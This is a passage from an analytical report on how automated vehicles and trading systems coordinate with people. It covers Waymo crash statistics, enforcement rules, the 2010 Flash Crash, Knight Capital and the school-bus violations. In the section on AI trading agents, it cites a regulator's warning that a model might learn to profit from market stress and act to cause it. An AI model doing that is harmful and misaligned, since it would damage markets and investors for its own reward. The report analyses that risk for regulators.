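| **Another car hits Waymo from behind** | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
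| **Only one vehicle** | 4 | 27 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| **Cyclist** | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| **Pedestrian** | 1 | 4 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than the human rate, and chance can't explain the difference. The results for cyclists and pedestrians are based on a total of four crashes, too few to support a conclusion. The absence of deaths is also inconclusive, because at the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, with about a one in three chance of none.

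The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, paid for the study, which has not yet been peer reviewed. Waymo supplied its own mileage. The comparison covers only Waymo because no national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and most other companies publish little or nothing. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

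The study also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but this figure somewhat overstates the cars' safety because almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, leaving fewer people to hurt. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but it had only two crashes there.

Waymo's own peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), has similar results over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent. Waymo continues the count on its website, without peer review, and reports 82% fewer injury crashes and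 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths up to June 2026.

The size of the reduction depends on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it includes an estimate of unreported injury crashes, but the same adjustment would raise 1.27 only to about 1.87. Much of the remaining difference is probably geographical. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay. Waymo's recent rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below the company's benchmark but only 64% below 1.87. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, since busy city streets have more crashes, but it relies on a model of how risk varies from street to street. Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than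 either benchmark, but the exact percentage is not settled.

### What a crash rate leaves out

In the crossing game analysed earlier, two strangers with no convention both waited in 55% of meetings and collided in fewer than 7%. A crash rate counts only the collisions, so a car that stopped whenever it was unsure could have an excellent crash record and still block the street several times a day.

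Popular Science describes such a case from 2026, in which a California driver said two Waymo cars cut her off and then blocked her for nearly 50 minutes. Driverless cars have also obstructed emergency crews. These events don't affect the crash rate if nobody hits anything, even though a patient can die because an ambulance was delayed.

CNN searched federal records and social media and found hundreds of driverless cars running red lights, driving towards oncoming traffic, ignoring emergency road closures or making other dangerous manoeuvres. These failures therefore aren't confined to a few cars, but the search doesn't show how common they are. People are more likely to film a driverless car that runs a red light than a human driver who does the same, and there is no matching count of human drivers.

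New state rules in California begin to fill this gap by requiring companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*. A car is often immobilised because its software has found no way to proceed, and hard braking often follows an event the software didn't predict. Both are much closer to failures of coordination than crashes are. Human drivers don't report either, so regulators will have no human rate for comparison, but they could compare the same fleet on different streets, or before and after a software update.

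### Who runs into whom

Crash records contain some evidence about coordination. If a driverless car brakes when the driver behind expects it to keep going, that driver may run into it. Most of the crashes that companies reported while testing automated cars in California between 2014 and 2017 were rear-end collisions of this kind, and the automated car was usually stopped or nearly stopped.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have, without calculating how often they crash. This doesn't require mileage data, so the study can include every company that reports to NHTSA. A rear-end crash between two human drivers involves one striking car and one struck car, so the ratio of striking to struck cars across all such crashes is 1. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio was 0.121 (95% confidence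 interval 0.05 to 0.23), which means they hit another car about once for every eight times they were hit.

This ratio would be low if driverless cars rarely hit the car in front, but also if they braked so abruptly that other drivers often hit them from behind. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars hit the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but the confidence interval just includes no difference. The low ratio therefore seems to come mainly from how rarely Waymo's cars hit the car in front.

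Waymo's more recent figures are less encouraging about crashes that other drivers cause. Its cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, 48% fewer than the 169 expected at the human rate, whereas they had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about one in six expected for human drivers.

Waymo doesn't divide the 88 crashes by who hit whom, but a rough estimate is possible. Human drivers would have hit another vehicle in about half of the 169 expected crashes, or 84, and been hit in about as many. If Waymo's cars hit others only 9% as often as human drivers would, as in the IIHS study, they did so in about 8 of the 88 crashes. Other drivers then hit Waymo's cars about 80 times, barely fewer than the 84 expected. That expected number includes Waymo's allowance for crashes that people don't report. Without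 the allowance, it would be about 57, and people would be hitting Waymo's cars more often than they hit each other's.

Perhaps a car can do little about a distracted driver behind it. Waymo's cars may also still brake in ways that people don't expect, which would cancel out some of the benefit of their quicker reactions. The records aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because they describe how the vehicles moved but not what each driver expected.

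Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the driverless car was stationary at impact in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. Where one vehicle turned into the other's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. Stopping may have been the safest response to a driver who was going to hit the car anyway, but a car that stops halfway through a turn may also cause someone else to misjudge the space. Researchers can use data on thousands of crashes to measure how often each pattern occurs, but they need to reconstruct individual crashes to find out why.

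The companies' descriptions aren't a reliable guide to the causes either. Jang used a language model to extract details from these descriptions and compared its answers with the damaged areas recorded for each vehicle. In 26 crashes, the damage indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's answer agreed in only 7. Jang attributes this to how the companies framed the events. For the rear-end comparison, Jang used the damage records instead.

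### Do drivers take advantage of the cars' caution?

In the games that Karpus and colleagues ran, people were more willing to exploit cooperative machines than cooperative people. On the road, the easiest way to do this is to pull in front of a car that will certainly brake. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) looked for such behaviour in 25,906 short recordings from Waymo's cars. The cars' sensors also track surrounding traffic, so the researchers could compare how people cut in front of a Waymo with how they cut in front of other drivers nearby.

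| Median unless stated | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of cut-ins** | 706 | 3,172 |
| **Gap on entering the lane** | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| **Share with a gap under 10 m** | 68% | 52% |
| **Share with a gap under 5 m** | 9% | 14% |
| **Speed of the car cutting in** | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| **Speed advantage over the car behind** | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

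Drivers typically left Waymo's cars two metres less room. The difference remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. They suggest that some drivers may deliberately exploit a car that they know won't compete for the space, while others may have learned that it brakes smoothly and reliably, and reasonably concluded that a smaller gap is safe. In the second case, the smaller gap would be a sign of successful coordination.

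Drivers may have accepted smaller gaps in front of a Waymo because they were pulling away from it faster, which makes a smaller gap safe. At the median speeds, the two-metre difference in gaps would disappear in about 2.3 seconds. Matching the cases by the speed of the car behind doesn't rule out this explanation, because the difference in speed between the two cars can still vary. The paper instead treats the larger speed difference as evidence that drivers expect a Waymo to make way for them. The smallest gaps were rarer in front of a Waymo, which also counts against widespread bullying.

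Other research also suggests that people leave driverless cars less room. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an automated car. Its researchers thought people were exploiting the car's defensive driving. Two further studies, one of which used recordings from Waymo's cars, found that people follow an automated car more closely than a human-driven one. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that people leave less room. The evidence that they do so to take advantage is weaker, because a car's position doesn't reveal its driver's reasons.

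Each recording also lasts only nine seconds. The recordings can show how people in general behave around a Waymo, but not whether a particular driver becomes bolder after meeting one every day for a year. Finding that out would require observing the same drivers repeatedly, or at least the same streets as the number of driverless cars grew.

Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that driverless cars keep at least two metres of extra room when a car in the next lane might cut in. This would restore the lost margin, but a larger gap may also lead more drivers to cut in. The researchers cite a game-theoretic argument that if a car always yields, everyone else does best to take the gap. To avoid this, a company might program its cars to give way less often or to follow local habits more closely.

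### Fitting in without breaking the law

Some local driving habits are illegal. Wang and colleagues cite research that found drivers who follow informal norms are easier for others to recognise and predict. But a manufacturer that programmed its cars to copy illegal habits would be choosing to break the law across a whole fleet, while a human driver who goes 5 km/h over the limit chooses to break it in only one car.

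Enforcement normally limits how far informal habits can drift from the law. A human driver who makes an illegal turn may get a fine and points on their licence, and eventually lose it. Other drivers may hoot or glare. These reactions sustain what Bicchieri calls the normative expectation. They don't have this effect on a driverless car, so any pressure has to reach the company behind it.

The registered owner has to pay a parking ticket regardless of who parked the car, so police can already ticket a driverless car in the usual way. Popular Science reports that Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, with fines totalling $65,065, or about $110 each. Its driverless cars covered 13.5 million miles there that year, so this is about one ticket for every 23,000 miles. At that price, a company might rather pay the fines than make its passengers walk further.

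Moving violations are different because traditional traffic law applies to a driver. In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn. They stopped it and spoke to a company representative through the car's speakers, but could not issue a ticket because state law allowed them to cite only a licensed person. Many other places that allow driverless cars still have no clear way to penalise them for these violations.

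Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to a driverless car's manufacturer. The notice goes into the state's records within 72 hours. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company has to correct. If the company can't correct the problem or the violations continue, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit. There are no fines or points. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Popular Science that this is "an indirect mechanism to enforcement".

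Even without a fine, a notice can have a wider effect than a ticket, because the company that receives it can change the behaviour of every car in its fleet, while a ticket corrects at most one driver. Because the DMV reviews each incident, it can also treat a software fault differently from a sensible decision to cross a line to get around an obstacle. This approach is close to what Slavkovik and colleagues proposed for artificial agents.

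A regulator is unlikely to suspend a taxi service over minor violations such as a few bad turns, so the new rules also give the DMV smaller penalties. The Los Angeles Times reports that it can limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. A company is more likely to expect a penalty if the regulator can impose it without putting the company out of business.

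Notices still cover only violations that an officer sees, and they encourage companies to follow the law rather than local expectations. A manufacturer can receive a notice if its car rolls slowly through a stop sign at an empty intersection, but may not receive one if the car waits at the sign until the drivers behind lose patience, even though the waiting car has coordinated worse with other drivers. The DMV could correct some of this imbalance by giving the reports on immobilised cars as much weight as the notices.

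The number of notices will tend to rise as the fleets grow, so the DMV has to divide it by miles driven. It could also rise because police watch driverless cars more closely, or fall because officers decide that the paperwork isn't worth the effort. To find out whether driverless cars obey the law better than human drivers do, researchers would have to observe both at the same junctions, whether or not police were there.

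## What financial market records show about automated trading and its safeguards

The exchange where Americans trade stock index futures records every trade to the second, along with the accounts that bought and sold, so researchers can reconstruct how thousands of people and programs reacted to each other in a crisis. Road regulators, by contrast, learn of a violation only if somebody notices it.

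### How a large sale became a crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The official account, by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it held. The company set a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Worries about Greek debt had already pushed prices down, and buy orders for E-minis had fallen by more than half since the morning.

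The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". This formula treats heavy trading as a sign that there are many buyers. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the program tries to sell 4,500, even though no new investor wants them. This sale took 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts using methods that took price and time into account.

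Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and hold what they buy only briefly.

| New York time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| **2:32** | The fund company's program starts selling |
| **2:41–2:44** | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them; the price falls about 3% |
| **2:45:13–2:45:27** | They trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but keep only about 200 more; the price falls another 1.7% |
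| **2:45:28** | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain; the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| **2:45:33** | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| **2:51** | The fund company's program finishes selling while prices are rising |

The high-frequency traders' programs had not malfunctioned. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, identified 16 such traders from their behaviour in the three days before the crash. The second-by-second relationship between their buying and the price was the same during the crash as before it. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Adding the slower traders who also bought and sold throughout the day, the total never exceeded 6,000, less than a tenth of what the fund company was selling. These limits made sense for each firm, but traders who plan to sell within minutes depend on someone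 else to buy.

Traders could also have misjudged how many buyers were left. Berman (2010), then a senior adviser at the SEC, describes its investigation with the CFTC in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*. Buy orders close to the current price, which traders could see, stayed steady for most of the day. But total buy orders fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m., and almost disappeared over the next few minutes.

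According to Euromoney's *Hot potato may be a red herring*, several market participants say that the fund company did not cause the crash. The timing partly supports them, because the program sold more than half of its contracts after the price had reached its lowest point. But it had already sold about 35,000 in the 13 minutes before that. Over those minutes, investors who were reducing their holdings, including the fund company, sold about 80,000 contracts, and those who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000. Without the fund company's 35,000, there would have been more buying than selling if everyone else had traded in the same way, which is doubtful because low prices attracted some of the buyers. The sale was probably large enough to overwhelm a market already short of buyers, but the records can't show what would have happened without it.

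The role of high-frequency traders is less disputed. In an earlier version of the research, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by the way they responded to the selling.

### Why buyers withdrew from the stock market

Many individual shares fell furthest after the futures had begun to recover. Firms that normally offered to buy and sell these shares had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far. Their staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. They told regulators in interviews that they didn't know whether prices were really falling so fast or their data was wrong. Some went back to trading by hand, but could follow only a few shares at a time.

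Each firm's pause was a reasonable precaution, but the firms paused at different times and under different conditions, so some had stopped while others kept sending orders. Berman gives the example of Procter & Gamble, whose shares were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. He calculates that about $25 million of buying at the first price would have stopped the further fall, but nobody provided it.

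With no realistic price available, some orders traded against stub quotes, which are offers so far from the market price that nobody expects to trade on them. People sold shares for a penny or bought them for $100,000 each. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening.

The cancellations protected the people who had sold for a penny, but uncertainty about them had already kept some buyers away. If a firm buys a share at a very low price and sells a similar one to limit its risk, and the exchange later cancels only the purchase, the firm still has to deliver what it sold. The exchanges chose the 60% threshold after the market had closed, so nobody could have known at 2:45 which trades would stand. Traders needed a rule they could look up at the time, but they faced what Kaplow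 calls a standard, whose content would be decided later.

### An expectation without an obligation

Investors expected realistic prices to be available at all times, as they were on ordinary days, but few firms had a duty to offer them. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the E-mini market imposed no such duty. Stock exchanges had once imposed one on market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell. According to the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues' *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011), competition had made registered market making much less profitable, and exchanges could no longer demand much in return. Where a duty to quote remained, firms could satisfy it with a stub quote, a price so far from the market that nobody was expected to accept it.

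Fast traders' regular supply of prices looks more like a profitable habit than a social norm, which helps to explain why it didn't continue as other traders expected. In Bicchieri's account, a social norm requires both an empirical expectation that others will follow it and a normative expectation, the belief that others think one should follow it. Traders had the empirical expectation, since fast traders had been there every day, but there is little sign of the normative one. The staff whom regulators interviewed described withdrawing as prudent, not as letting anyone down. Traders in the E-mini market also can't see whose orders they are trading against, so they can't reproach or avoid a firm that disappears in a crisis.

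Within six months, regulators had turned several of these expectations into rules, which the SEC (2010) summarised:

| Expectation | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Market makers quote realistic prices** | They must quote within 8% of the best available price for the larger shares, 20% near the opening and close, and 30% for other shares |
| **Everyone stops at the same time** | All exchanges pause trading in a share that moves more than 10% in five minutes |
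| **Trades stand unless clearly mistaken** | Exchanges must make clear in advance how and when they will cancel trades |
| **Brokers catch mistaken orders** | Brokers must have risk controls on every order they send to an exchange |

If the highest bid for a large company's shares is $50, a market maker entering a quote must bid at least $46. This rule prevents sales at a penny, but a market maker can still meet it with a bid it doesn't expect to trade at.

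The advisory committee was wary of imposing heavier obligations on market makers. Even the old obligations had done little in extreme conditions, because the risk to market makers was too great. The committee preferred to consider incentives, such as larger payments to firms that offer prices in turbulent markets. A firm that has run out of capital can't keep buying even if a rule requires it, so a regulator can set standards for quotes more easily than it can guarantee that firms will offer them.

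### Knight Capital had a rule to follow

An early test of the rule on risk controls came on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million. Its software had sent millions of unintended orders to the market over 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the failure.

Knight's software split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them until a counter showed that it had bought or sold the full amount. Knight stopped using one function of this software in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter and didn't test whether the old function still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace the old function and reused the switch that had once turned it on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers. When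 the market opened on 1 August, the switch started the new code on seven servers and the old function on the eighth. The old function kept sending orders because it no longer received the counter's signal to stop.

The faulty server processed only 212 small customer orders but traded 397 million shares, an average of nearly 1.9 million per order. A simple check could have caught this:

shares already traded + shares in outstanding orders ≤ shares the customer ordered

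Knight had controls earlier in the process, but nothing that compared the orders leaving this software with those entering it. It also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares began to accumulate, but exceeding the limit didn't stop any orders. By the end, the firm's unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion. The screen staff used to monitor these positions did not display the limits or sound an alarm.

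Before the market opened, another of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the faulty function. The emails could have warned staff, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived. At Penda's clinics, too, warnings changed little until colleagues and managers made clear that they expected clinicians to act on them.

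The market access rule required controls "reasonably designed" to prevent mistaken orders and orders beyond preset capital limits. It did not set those limits or say how to build the controls, so each broker had to decide both for itself. Knight largely checked that its existing controls worked, when it should have asked what would happen if its software failed. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. That was less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost it. If the prospect of a loss that large did not lead Knight to build adequate controls, a somewhat larger fine probably wouldn't have either. Inspecting controls before they fail would be more useful than a larger fine.

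This is a single case, which regulators investigated because it went wrong. The same rule may have stopped many similar mistakes at other firms, but mistakes that were stopped would not leave this kind of record.

### How trading halts and price bands work

A halt works somewhat like a traffic light, because it stops everyone at once and everyone knows it. The futures exchange's five-second pause in 2010 came from an automatic safeguard against stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a given level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to set off another. Kirilenko and colleagues explain the procedure:

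1. Before carrying out a trade, the exchange's computer checks whether a chain of stop orders would move the price outside a set range, which was 6 index points for the E-mini, or a little over half a percent at the time.
2. If it would, trading stops for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders.
3. The exchange holds an auction, as it does each morning, to find a new starting price.
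4. Normal trading resumes.

Under the stock market's new rule, a 10% price move within five minutes stopped trading in that share for at least five minutes, and the share's main exchange then held an auction. The advisory committee pointed out that a single mistaken trade could stop trading in a share, and that trading remained stopped even if buyers came back after a few seconds.

A price band deals with both, because it blocks the mistaken trade. Suppose a share has averaged $40 over the last five minutes and the band is 5% either side, so trades can take place only between $38 and $42. Someone mistakenly tries to sell at $30. Under the pause rule, the sale could go through and halt trading, but the band would block it. Trading then continues if a buyer soon offers $38.50, and pauses if no buyer makes an offer within the band. The committee recommended combining bands with pauses, and the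 SEC approved a version of this in 2012.

Market-wide halts also existed in 2010, but they could not have helped because they required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index before 2:30 p.m.

The recovery after the five-second pause is encouraging evidence for halts, since selling pressure eased and buying interest increased while trading was stopped. But this is one event, and prices that have fallen so fast may recover without a halt. The pause applied only to futures, and shares continued to fall after it because the firms that trade them had no common signal to stop or restart.

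### When traders see the halt coming

China's experience in January 2016 suggests that a halt can also speed up the fall it is meant to stop. From 4 January, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On the first day, the index fell 5% and trading stopped. Within minutes of trading resuming, the index was down 7%, which closed the market. The same thing happened on 7 January, this time within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the system after four days.

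A fall of 5% left an investor little time to sell before the market closed. Suppose she can sell now at 1% below the price she wants, but expects to lose 5% if the market closes first and she has to wait until the next day. She should sell now if she thinks the chance of a closure is more than 20%. Other investors make the same calculation, and their selling makes a closure more likely, which economists call the magnet effect.

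In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) show that halting trading when a share's price falls to a threshold can make the price more likely to reach that threshold, even if nobody panics. In their model, investors disagree about the share's prospects, and the optimistic ones borrow to buy more of it. They can't sell during a halt if things get worse, so they have to reduce their borrowing before it begins, which leaves the more pessimistic investors to set the price. Because everyone foresees this, the price is lower and more volatile even before it reaches the threshold, and it reaches the threshold more often than it would reach the same level in a market without halts.

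The model leaves out much of the confusion that halts are supposed to relieve, such as firms' uncertainty about whether their data is correct. It therefore shows a way halts can do harm, but not that the harm exceeds the benefit. China's experiment can't isolate the threshold's effect either, because investors were already worried about a weakening currency and the end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Prices might have fallen sharply without a threshold.

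Supporters of halts can point to March 2020, when sell-offs driven by fears about the pandemic triggered four halts across the whole US stock market. Each halt came after a 7% fall and lasted 15 minutes, and the market did not reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, the exchanges were assessing a system they run, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it. The contrast with China still suggests that the distance between thresholds matters, because the gap between the first and second thresholds was six percentage points in the US and two in China.

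When the threshold for a trading halt is public, everyone knows when to stop, but traders can also rush to sell before the halt. Keeping the threshold secret would bring back the uncertainty that drove buyers away in 2010. It is probably better to set thresholds far enough apart that reaching one doesn't make the next seem imminent.

### From fixed programs to learning agents

The fund company's program in the 2010 crash applied a formula, and Knight's program kept repeating an instruction after it should have stopped. Both were older kinds of trading software that neither used a language model nor learned from their own results, so these cases don't show how AI agents that do either would behave in a crisis.

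Financial authorities have mostly warned about what AI trading agents might do. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warns that firms using similar models could take similar positions and all sell at once under stress. It adds that a model could learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, reports that firms already use AI in algorithmic trading and investment research. The Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 countries, reports in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that authorities lack data and are still at an early stage in tracking which firms use AI and how far they depend on the same suppliers.

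Researchers have begun to test whether language models herd, or copy other traders against their own information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, repeated classic laboratory experiments with language models instead of people. Each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. If the price already reflects the earlier trades, traders usually do best to follow their own hint. The models did this more consistently than people had, but they could be led to herd when they were told to maximise profit and copying others was profitable.

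This is reassuring about imitation, but traders can all sell at once without imitating each other. Suppose 100 independent traders each have a 10% chance of selling after a certain piece of news. On average ten sell, and more than 30 almost never do. If all 100 use the same model and it reacts identically for each, the average is still ten, but one time in ten they all sell. A test that gives each agent a different hint can't detect this risk. A related risk appeared in the naming game, where a group of identical agents developed a strong preference that no single agent had shown at the start.

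Some lessons from the older programs should still apply. Any trader with limited capital will stop buying at some point, however it makes its decisions. If their training includes earlier halts, learning agents may also react to a known threshold before the market reaches it, perhaps without being told about it. A control that counts orders and shares just before they reach the exchange works the same way whatever produced the orders. It would miss some dangers, such as agents that learn to collude through orders that each look normal.

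Testing in advance is less reliable for AI agents that continue to learn. The advisory committee wanted firms to show that they had carefully evaluated how an algorithm would behave in volatile markets. For a fixed program, such a test remains valid until somebody changes the code, though Knight failed to test even a fixed program properly. An agent that continues to learn may stop behaving as it did in the test without its owner noticing any change. The owner would have to repeat the test regularly and keep the limits on the agent's orders in separate software that the agent can't change.

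## What accident and incident investigations in transport show

Regulators could reconstruct Knight Capital's failure because its systems had recorded every order. Transport investigators similarly use video, vehicle logs and interviews to establish what each party did and could have known. Their investigations can explain how rules fail in practice, which crash rates don't. Sometimes nobody has written a rule for the situation. In other cases someone misapplies a rule, two rules conflict, or a rule depends on people who can't do what it requires.

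### A clear rule and a wrong answer

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while picking up or dropping off children, and to stay stopped until the bus has finished. On a road without a median, this applies to traffic in both directions. Applying the rule takes very little judgement, yet Waymo's cars repeatedly broke it in Austin.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, has reconstructed one of these violations. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a bus was picking up children at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, as an empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction.

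1. The Waymo stops for the bus, before any other vehicle does.
2. Three cars pass the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sends its remote assistance staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passes the bus, in the lane to the Waymo's right.
5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answers "No".
6. The Waymo drives past the bus while the stop arms are still out, and the car behind it follows.

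Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone. The Waymo had obeyed the law until a person gave it a false answer, so the rule was clear but someone misapplied it.

The NTSB's report is preliminary and assigns no cause. In January 2026 the board said the investigation could take 12 to 14 months (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*), so a final report is likely in early 2027. For now, nobody outside the investigation knows what the agent could see, or for how long. Shepardson writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send its question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

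The passing cars may also have misled the agent. Four drivers had passed the bus by the time the agent answered, and someone watching a video feed could reasonably have taken this as a sign that the bus's signals were off. People often learn what a situation requires by watching others, but this misleads them when the others are breaking the law.

The design of Waymo's exchange also matters, because a wrong "No" is much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes". Suppose that driving past a bus while children are boarding is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. The car should then go only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 0.1%. If the car's software puts that chance at 50%, and agents answer correctly 95% of the time, a "No" lowers it to 5%, which is still 50 times the limit. A "Yes" needs no checking, because a mistaken one causes only a short delay. Waymo could therefore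 require a second agent to confirm every "No", or keep the car where it is until its cameras show the stop arms folding in.

### Two instructions that conflicted

Waymo gives a different explanation for at least 12 earlier citations. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

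Each instruction makes sense on its own, and both had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The problem began when a new release changed how the cars predict other road users' actions. The new predictions caused the software to classify a car as obstructing someone when it should have stayed where it was. Waymo responded by adding a rule that staying stopped for a school bus takes precedence over getting out of the way.

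A formal check like the one that found the care robot's contradictory rules could have found this conflict too, but only if its model included a car obstructing a stopped bus. Engineers might well have left that case out, since a bus with its stop arms extended isn't about to move. The change to the prediction software exposed a conflict between two unchanged instructions, so engineers need to repeat such checks after every update, even if the rules stay the same.

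The dates below come from Waymo's recall report, the Austin school district, the NTSB, and two investigations by NHTSA, the road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describe the two investigations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **Mid-September 2025** | Waymo installs the new release across most of its fleet |
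| **22 September** | A Waymo drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children are getting off |
| **17 October** | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| **5–17 November** | Waymo installs the remedy on all affected cars |
| **20 November** | The Austin school district counts 19 violations since the start of the school year |
| **10 December** | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
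| **12 January 2026** | A Waymo passes a bus after the remote agent's "No" |
| **November 2026** | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked |

### Did the remedy work?

The school district thought the update had not solved the problem. Its lawyers wrote to Waymo on 20 November that five of the 19 violations had happened after the company said on 5 November that it had updated the software. In one of them, Austin ISD (2025) wrote, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. But Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of the five cars may have been running the old software.

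The violations continued after that date. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests, and two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January, the district's count had reached 24, five more than about eight weeks earlier. That is 0.6 a week, compared with the 1.5 a week the district had calculated in November. The winter holiday accounts for part of the decline.

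Phil Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on automated vehicles for about 30 years, doubts Waymo's explanation. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he writes that many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down, and that a car that never stopped can't have set off again to clear the bus's path. His objection is persuasive for those incidents. Some of the cars may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, and a precedence rule would not help with that.

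Koopman also counts the November update and the December recall as two failed fixes. Waymo's recall report describes only one fix for one fault, because the recall was the formal notice of software that the cars already had. At least one later violation, on 12 January, involved a human error that this fix could not have prevented.

NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. The regulator says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. The update therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. For example, if there were three violations a week for the nine weeks before the update was complete and one a week for 30 school weeks afterwards, 30 of the 57 violations would have come after the update, even though it had cut the weekly rate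 by two thirds. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

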